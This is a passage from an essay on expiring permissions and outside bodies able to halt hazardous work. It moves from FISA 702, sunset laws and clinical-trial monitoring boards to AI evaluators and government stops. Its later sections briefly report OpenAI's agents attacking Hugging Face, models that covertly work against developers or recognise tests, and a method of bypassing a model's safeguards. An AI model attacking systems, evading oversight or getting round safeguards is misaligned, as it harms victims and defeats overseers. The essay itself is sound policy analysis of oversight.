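These last two endings were gradual. Independent counsels already at work could continue until they considered their cases finished. The FBI could still use section 215 in investigations it had opened before the deadline, and for new ones it fell back on an older, narrower power. Clauses that let existing work continue avoid chaos, but they also mean that the expiry of a permission may not stop much for some time.

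### Section 702 and its moving deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a larger-scale example of this. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The government estimates that there were 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans. Critics in both parties want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for an American's messages.

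Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson tried after midnight on the preceding Friday to pass a five-year extension with modest changes, but a dozen Republicans blocked it. He then tried an 18-month extension with no changes, which 20 Republicans blocked. After 2 a.m. the House agreed to a ten-day extension without a recorded vote, and the Senate did the same later that day, after most of its members had left town.

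Lawmakers handled the second deadline in much the same way, postponing the question for the second time in a month by changing a date. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal with some new controls, but Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate would not accept it. The Senate sent over another short extension instead, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports. The extension's main operative words, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), replace "April 30, 2026" with "June 12, 2026".

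In June Congress could not agree on renewal, and the surveillance power lapsed on the 12th for the first time since 2008. Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The dispute that finally blocked renewal was largely about this appointment, and Congress had not concluded that the surveillance was harmful or useless. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

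Yet the surveillance continued, because any order in force when the law ends remains in force until the order itself expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March the surveillance court had approved a year of collection, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and the court can still punish companies that refuse to help. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might stop cooperating.

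The agencies' supporters had also looked for a way round the deadline. The week before it, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Others have since tried to attach the renewal to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers who wanted to end the surveillance would then have to vote against the defence bill as well, and would lose most of the advantage that the sunset clause gave them. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

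### Does a deadline bring a review?

Gersen argues that temporary laws have an informational advantage, because lawmakers can see how a law works before they decide whether to keep it. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The history of section 702 gives some support to both views. When Congress renewed it in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches about Americans into law, but the two extensions of April 2026 made no improvements. The FBI's own figures show searches about Americans falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. However, the FBI had begun tightening its rules before 2024, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the approaching deadline.

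Information relevant to a renewal can also arrive too late. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, though it approved the programme for another year. The government's deadline for reviewing the ruling for publication passed in September, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that it had still published nothing almost two weeks later. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Meanwhile officials were pressing Congress to renew the power by the end of the year. No rule made renewal depend on the ruling's release, so missing the deadline carried no automatic penalty.

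*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a different explanation of when lawmakers renew. In its model, the decision depends on whether the key lawmakers all prefer some alternative to the permanent law that returns after a lapse, regardless of what the expiring law said. Suppose surveillance power is measured from 0 to 10, one lawmaker wants 4, another wants 8, and a new law needs both. If a lapse would take the power to 0, both would prefer a compromise at 6, so they will renew in some form. If a lapse would take it to 5, the first would oppose any increase and the second would oppose any cut, so they will pass nothing.

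On this account, lawmakers could let section 702 lapse in June because its transition clause meant that little would change. The harder test will come in March 2027, when the court's approval runs out and agencies have to seek individual orders instead. By the same reasoning, if the funders and regulators of a hazardous research programme find a complete shutdown unthinkable, they will keep renewing its licence whatever a review finds, unless they have an acceptable alternative ready.

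### Routine renewal in Texas and at nuclear plants

Since 1977 Texas has tried to make review systematic by giving most state agencies an expiry date, typically twelve years ahead. A Sunset Advisory Commission examines each agency before the legislature decides whether to keep it. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews, after which the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and abolished another 54 (9 per cent) while moving or merging their work. The share of agencies eventually abolished is higher, because many of the reviews covered agencies that had been reviewed before.

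An agency's work may continue after the agency is abolished. In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to keep it, but moved the lottery to another department. That was probably sensible for a lottery, but transferring a dangerous activity to another department would not halt it.

The commission reports that 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. An agency that improves under threat of abolition is a success for the process even though it survives. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the review as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's veto credible. The threat may weaken with repetition. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that early reviews across the states eliminated the weakest agencies, and the survivors then learned how to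 get through the process.

Some people exploit the need for renewal. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that interest groups use must-pass renewal bills to enlarge agencies. In 2017 a bill to extend several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, stalled, and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick used it as leverage to force a special session on unrelated measures. He got the session, and the legislature then extended the agencies.

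American nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to hazardous research. The law limits a reactor's first licence to 40 years, which Congress chose for economic and antitrust reasons, not because it expected reactors to wear out by then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has renewed most of these licences for another 20 years, and it rarely if ever refuses an application after a full review. Owners have closed several plants, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee, soon after renewal because the plants were losing money.

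Such a record could mean that the regulator is too lenient, or that owners spend heavily on repairs before they apply and don't apply for plants that would fail. The licensing rules do favour continued operation, however. If an owner applies at least five years before the licence expires, the old licence stays in force until the regulator decides. One reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, ran for about five years past its original expiry date under this rule. Delay by the regulator therefore keeps the reactor running, whereas an expiring permission is supposed to stop it unless the regulator approves a renewal.

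### The Iran snapback

Diplomats used the same logic in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Resolution 2231 therefore included a "snapback" procedure, which let any state taking part in the deal notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. Unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old ones came back. Because the vote was on continuing relief, a veto could only help bring the sanctions back.

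Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in late August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a later Russian and Chinese attempt to delay their return by six months also failed. The European governments, the United States and the UN Secretariat hold that the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to Guinee360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026).

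Russia and China say that nobody validly triggered the mechanism, and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran also argues that the three European states had no standing to use it because they had broken their own obligations, as Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports. Most of the Council accepted a similar argument in 2020, when it rejected an attempt by the United States to use the mechanism two years after leaving the deal. The text had removed the veto over the outcome but left room to dispute who could trigger the mechanism.

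The European governments' power to restore sanctions was itself due to expire. Because the procedure took 30 days, they had to begin by mid-September or lose that power. Anyone whose power is about to expire may act before the evidence warrants it, because waiting for better evidence would mean never being able to act.

The sanctions were also easier to restore than to enforce. The default could restore the legal duty without Russia's or China's consent, but the Council still needed their consent to appoint anyone to monitor compliance. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the monitoring experts' mandate, although a majority of the Council had voted for it. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and the sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work.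 Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every member state.

### What an expiring research licence would need

A licence for a hazardous research programme should expire before its holder has spent most of the money. Suppose a programme costs 100 and its backers expect it to be worth 120 to them, until new evidence of danger lowers that to 60. If the licence comes up for renewal when they have spent 20, finishing would cost another 80, so they would do better to stop. If it comes up when they have spent 70, finishing would cost only 30, so they will want to continue, even if they ignore the money already spent. For an AI model, this suggests a renewal date before each very large training run, not just before release.

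The body that renews the licence should lose nothing by refusing. That rules out the developer and its investors, and probably any ministry that has promised voters the benefits of the work. Funding can also give a regulator a less obvious reason to renew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses, so each plant that closes leaves fewer companies to pay. A fixed public budget would avoid this. But a body with no stake in the work may know too little to judge it, and would then have to hire assessors whose careers did not depend on the developer.

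The evidence should be due well before the vote, and missing the deadline should have a consequence. For example, a licence could lapse unless the developer has submitted its test results, and an outside assessor has published a report on them, at least 60 days before the decision. If such a rule had applied to section 702, officials who wanted a renewal would have had a strong reason to release the court's ruling on time. The rule should also allow for delays by the assessor, because otherwise a slow or hostile assessor could stop the work by failing to report.

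Temporary extensions need a limit too, since Congress used two within a month to put off its decision. One option is to allow one short extension, during which the developer may do safety work but not train more capable models. Any transition clause should cover only what a safe shutdown requires, because a clause like section 702's would let a programme run for months after its permission had ended.

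Even so, a faction could hold up the licence to get its way in an unrelated dispute. A government could lose useful research because two factions were quarrelling over an appointment, and a company would find it hard to plan a multi-year project around a yearly vote. A separate vote on the licence by a small specialist body, instead of a legislature, would reduce the risk of the licence being used as leverage, but it would also give the developer fewer people to persuade.

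So far, AI law has used expiry mainly for narrower purposes. Under the European Union's AI Act, certificates that outside bodies issue for certain high-risk systems last at most four or five years, and extending them requires a new assessment. These permissions depend on evidence, but they cover finished products, such as some biometric systems. The act also lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions for up to six months. A company can extend the test by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Where national law allows tacit approval, the original application counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days.

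US Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act of 2025 would grant AI companies two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. If a waiver lapsed, the company would have to follow the ordinary rules again, but the lapse would not require it to stop developing anything. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to hold a licence that expires unless renewed in order to train a frontier model.

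## Outside bodies with the power to call a stop

If a permission does not expire on its own, somebody has to decide that the work should stop. A third-party trigger gives that decision to someone other than the developer, such as a committee, an auditor or a government department. Many arrangements fit this description, and the outsider's powers vary widely among them.

### Four separate powers

An outside body may have the power to see what is happening inside a project, publish what it finds, advise a halt or order one. Phrases like "independent oversight" do not distinguish between these powers, but a body can easily have one without the others. For example, an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may have full access to a project but be unable to warn anyone about it, and a minister may be able to close a laboratory without knowing what happens inside it.

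Publishing works only if customers, investors or officials respond to what they read, and advice works only if the recipient would find it awkward to refuse. An order doesn't depend on either condition, but a mistaken order does more damage than mistaken advice, which a developer can ignore. People subject to orders therefore usually want stated reasons and a right of appeal.

### The monitoring board of a clinical trial

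Medicine has the longest experience of outsiders who watch an experiment and say when it should end. Since the 1960s, large drug trials have increasingly had a data monitoring committee, or data and safety monitoring board. This small group consists mostly of doctors who know the disease, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. Members should have no part in running the trial and no financial stake in its result. The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) normally appoints and pays them.

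In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A separate statistician who does know prepares results for each group and shows them only to the board. The board therefore knows more about the danger than the sponsor does, which is very unusual for an outside body. The results are kept from doctors because, if they learned halfway through that the drug seemed to be working, many would hesitate to give new patients a placebo, and the trial might end without a clear answer. They are kept from the sponsor because it might alter the trial to suit the result.

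The board looks at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between the groups with z, which is that difference divided by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the end will give a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5 per cent of the time. A board that tested five times, and stopped as soon as z passed 1.96, would raise a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time.

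In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that starts very high and comes down as the data accumulate. With K equally spaced looks, the board considers stopping at look k if

|z| ≥ C × √(K/k)

where C keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. For five looks, C is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Chance of so large a z at that look if the drug does nothing |
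|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Suppose each look adds 200 patients to each group, and the death rates stay at 20 per cent on the placebo and 12 per cent on the drug. Then z is about 2.2 at the first look, 3.1 at the second and 3.8 at the third. The board would let the trial continue after the first two looks and stop it at the third.

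Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. They also treat the stopping boundary as a guideline, since a result from another trial or an unexpected side effect may matter more than the main measure. But everyone agrees on how much evidence is enough before anyone has a stake in a particular number, so a sponsor would find it hard to argue afterwards that the threshold was too low.

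An AI monitoring board would have to rely on judgement much more than a clinical trial board does. A trial has a comparison group, a measured outcome and a known number of patients still to come. AI assessors have no single quantity they can track through a training run to learn whether a model is becoming dangerous. Anthropic spent months in 2025 and 2026 unable to show that its models' risk was either low or high.

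### The hormone trial of 2002

By the 1990s, millions of American women were taking hormones after menopause, partly because many doctors believed the hormones protected the heart. The National Institutes of Health tested that belief in the Women's Health Initiative. One trial gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and was due to follow them for about eight and a half years.

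The board first had participants told, in 2000 and 2001, about a small early rise in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, while the trial went on. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, it recommended stopping the trial because the breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm and an index combining the main outcomes also pointed to more harm than benefit. The NIH agreed and told the women in July to stop taking the pills. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more cases of breast cancer, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 7 more heart attacks or coronary deaths than in the placebo group. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

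The halt was justified for the women in the trial, whose average age was 63. Many younger women also stopped the treatment, though later analyses suggested the balance of risks was better for women who started closer to menopause. The board had decided only whether one trial should continue, and it could not control how doctors and patients interpreted that decision.

In 2004 the NIH ended treatment in a sister trial of oestrogen alone because of extra strokes, although the results had crossed no stopping boundary and the monitoring board was divided. As sponsor, the NIH was entitled to do so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, treats a monitoring board as an adviser, and the sponsor normally keeps the final decision.

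Sponsors rarely reject a monitoring board's advice to stop a trial for safety, partly because few companies would want to explain in court why they had carried on, and partly because the FDA can stop the trial itself by imposing a clinical hold. The FDA must give the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days of imposing the hold, and the sponsor can then reply with new evidence and ask to resume.

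### How a board went over AstraZeneca's head

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in a large trial run mainly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board had already seen later data, which put the figure between 69 and 74 per cent. The board wrote to the company and the federal health agencies involved. Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had convened the board, made public the board's concern that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information". Within three days the company published a fuller analysis that put the figure at 76 per cent.

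The dispute was over a press release, and nobody was proposing a halt. The board could still act because it could see the data for itself and report to someone other than AstraZeneca. A board appointed by AstraZeneca alone, and reporting only to AstraZeneca, would have had little choice but to resign or keep quiet.

### A balloon that never flew

Advice stopped a Harvard experiment outright in 2021. The experiment, SCoPEx, was meant to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere to study whether such particles could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its first flight, planned for that June from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust.

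Harvard had set up an outside advisory committee for the project. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled, and complained that nobody had consulted it. At the end of March the committee advised the researchers to suspend the flight until they had consulted the Saami, and the researchers agreed. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also pulled out, so the committee's advice may not have been decisive. Harvard announced in 2024 that the project was over.

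The SCoPEx equipment test posed almost no physical danger. The committee was concerned about who should have a say in research that might lead to something much larger, and the researchers' supporters could fairly call the halt excessive. The halt also had no clear condition for lifting it. A trial team knows what z-value it needs, but the SCoPEx researchers had no comparable way to tell when they had consulted enough people, and the postponement became permanent.

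### The promise of employee-like access

Until 2026, outside testing of AI models mostly meant examining a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this is inadequate. A model may do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face attack arose during development, long before any final test would have taken place.

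In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how models were being trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day, but neither man offered the evaluators any authority to call a stop.

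Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI itself began to define the job of outside assessors, publishing four areas and seven principles for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of the principles was time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

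| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to, and may withhold information on security, property or technical grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; the terms of a second, broader assessment are not settled |
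| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### What the assessors may see and publish

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, gives the clearest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). They can also read safety documents, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security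 problems.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so this right could cover much of the report. Apollo has a firmer safeguard, quoted by Mowshowitz, which bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

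Apollo also cannot publish anything based on its interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. An employee who reveals something damaging therefore gives Apollo a lead to follow up, and OpenAI has some influence over whether the public hears of it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

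Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This warns readers that evidence is missing, even when the report cannot describe it, and gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. OpenAI's most troubling discoveries in 2026 concerned unreleased models, which Transluce may not discuss in public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. That committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, whereas AstraZeneca's monitors could turn to a federal agency.

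Transluce's terms cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, but include no power to halt a training run or a release. Descriptions of the other three agreements don't mention such a power either. The assessors can tell OpenAI that a run looks dangerous, and OpenAI may well listen, but it has not promised to stop if they warn it.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. None of the four can read employees' messages on OpenAI's Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

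Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that no agreement covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Amodei gave embedded evaluators this kind of check as their first task, and it matters most for a promise to stop. A team that studies misbehaviour in one training run may learn a lot about models without discovering that executives ignored a threshold.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and according to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why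 auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. This answer is plausible but incomplete. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Some screening is also reasonable, since an assessor who leaked a model's weights could cause the kind of harm the assessment was meant to prevent.

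Early signs from the pilot are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its report is brief, but if the quotation is accurate, the pilot's scope was shrinking within three weeks of the announcement.

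### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic had gone further by then. METR spent several months investigating how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research, and published its conclusions in early November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI doing research was probably behind most of the increase.

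METR published something uncomfortable about Anthropic shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is good evidence that Anthropic's arrangement has some independence. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that most affected METR's view of the risk. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning.

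Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Her judgement is not binding, since Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and since February its policy has contained no promise to pause. Cotra could post her opinion online, but she could not call for a vote on stopping, as a board member in a drug trial could if they believed the results had crossed a boundary.

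### A stop without a published finding

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

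The government cited a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but it never published the directive, its legal basis or a specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that people could get similar capabilities from other public models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier (a filter that checks requests and answers) to block the method.

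The directive worked as a restraint, since Anthropic complied at once and the models were unavailable to the general public for nineteen days. Nobody outside can assess the judgement about danger behind it. If Anthropic was right, the government deprived paying customers of a product because of a flaw that rival products shared. Even if the government was right, the public still doesn't know how serious the flaw was or what other models should have to withstand. The FDA would have had to explain a hold in writing within a month.

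Perez admires only one part of the episode, the government's decision to restore access in stages and on evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Most laws about stopping AI hardly mention how to restore a system afterward.

The government also got OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 that month without issuing an order. OpenAI complied under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the directive had expressly declined to create mandatory licensing or pre-approval. Officials could therefore interrupt two leading developers in June 2026 without any law specifying when they should. Such powers can protect people in an emergency, but companies that depend on official goodwill may also comply with requests that have little to do with safety.

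### How little the law provides

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, but does not specify who should press it or on what evidence. US state AI laws mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and do not give officials the power to order a halt.

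He also analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where somebody could have stopped the system, the missing element was usually legal authority for economic, social and informational harms, and technical means for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions deserve some caution. The distinction is still helpful, because a regulator with a new power to halt agents would achieve little if nobody could find and shut down every copy. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim's own staff and software ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

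The European Commission has the strongest authority in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can call on the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses, which makes the request very close to an order. But this power mainly covers what companies sell in Europe, and would do little about a model that a developer in California trains and uses only internally.

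The United States chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

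A company can also fall back on a weak common standard when it has promised something stronger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting its November assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which required much more.

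### Amodei's regulator

In November Amodei outlined a law that would go beyond the Accord. It has five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His proposals include a regulator able to block training and a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it in capabilities research.

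The waiting period would make the regulator considerably more useful by giving it time to test a trained model before the company uses it to build a successor. Before training, officials could judge only a forecast, and once that use begins, they may be too late. If assessors needed 10 days to get access, 30 to run their tests and 15 to agree on what the results mean, they would finish in 55 days. That is within the shortest wait Amodei proposes but longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

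The effect of a deadline would depend largely on what happened if the regulator missed it. An American drug trial may begin 30 days after the sponsor applies unless the FDA objects. If AI law worked the same way, a developer would benefit from an understaffed regulator and have little reason to help it hire more people.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. A restraint that binds all its rivals would hurt it less than the same restraint adopted alone, and smaller competitors could struggle to afford demanding audits. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. The accusation doesn't make the proposal wrong, since any workable rule of this kind would have to bind everyone near the frontier, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details.

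### Dependence on the developer

A trial board sees results that the sponsor cannot, whereas an AI assessor usually sees what the developer has chosen to show it. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators had a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

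Part of the medical arrangement might transfer. An outside body could keep its own secret tests, run them at fixed points during training and see the results before the developer did. The developer could not then prepare the model for them or choose which results to pass on. It would still own the model and could run similar tests itself, so the outside body's advantage would be smaller than a trial board's. The developer would also have to accept interruptions to a very expensive training run.

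Assessors can also depend on developers financially, which is a subtler problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thinks its assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour. Even an unpaid assessor may soften a finding if it hopes to be invited back, and OpenAI can decide not to renew a pilot without giving a reason. A developer can end an assessor's work far more easily than Congress could remove the Comptroller General, who lost his role in the American deficit law because Congress had that power.

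Sponsors have funded trial boards for decades, and many boards have still advised stopping. Board members usually have other careers, as university doctors or statisticians, and no single sponsor can ruin them. Very few AI assessors are in that position, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an organisation that loses the trust of two of them loses access to most of what it assesses.

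Legal independence would not entirely solve this. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where American supervisors work inside the largest banks, have a legal right to information and can issue orders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks. The supervisors had been slow to use their authority, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

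### Stopping the wrong thing

Regulators may also be too quick to halt a project. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 5 whether or not it was needed, and the disaster it might prevent would cause a loss of 100. A regulator should then stop any project with more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If it stops ten projects that each carry a 10 per cent chance, every decision is right, yet on average nine of the ten projects would have been harmless. The developers of those nine will complain, and in hindsight each will have a good case.

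A regulator that expects to be judged in this way may wait for near-certainty, which is too late for a catastrophic risk. Officials can also stop work too readily, because the public blames them for a disaster they permitted and seldom notices a benefit that never arrived. A published standard of evidence helps with both problems, since people can then judge a stop by what the regulator knew when it acted. Trial boards have such a standard in the stopping boundary, but the June directive had no published standard.

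One remedy is to let an agency halt a model at once on limited evidence, but have the order lapse after three weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and an independent panel or court confirms it. Details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how to defeat a safeguard, would stay secret, but the panel could see them in private. The directive against Anthropic lasted nineteen days, so the government could have imposed the same halt under this rule without publishing anything. It would still have had to start preparing an explanation on the first day, in case the problem took longer to fix.

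## Independent boards within a company or institution

An outside assessor usually sees only what a developer chooses to show. Directors can see more because the law generally lets them inspect the company's records and question its managers. Some organisations have therefore given a board or committee of their own the power to refuse permission for work. Its members do not answer to the people running that work.

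Many boards call themselves independent. Five questions help to judge the claim:

- Who appoints the members?
- Who can remove them?
- What do they get to know?
- What can they order?
- Who can rewrite their powers?

A bad answer to any of these questions can undermine good answers to the others. Members picked by the chief executive may never want to refuse, and an owner who can dismiss members may do so after their first refusal. A board that relies on managers for information may not learn that there is anything to refuse. The question about rewriting is easy to overlook, but whoever can rewrite a board's powers can change the other four answers without openly breaking a rule.

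### Why governments hand over interest rates

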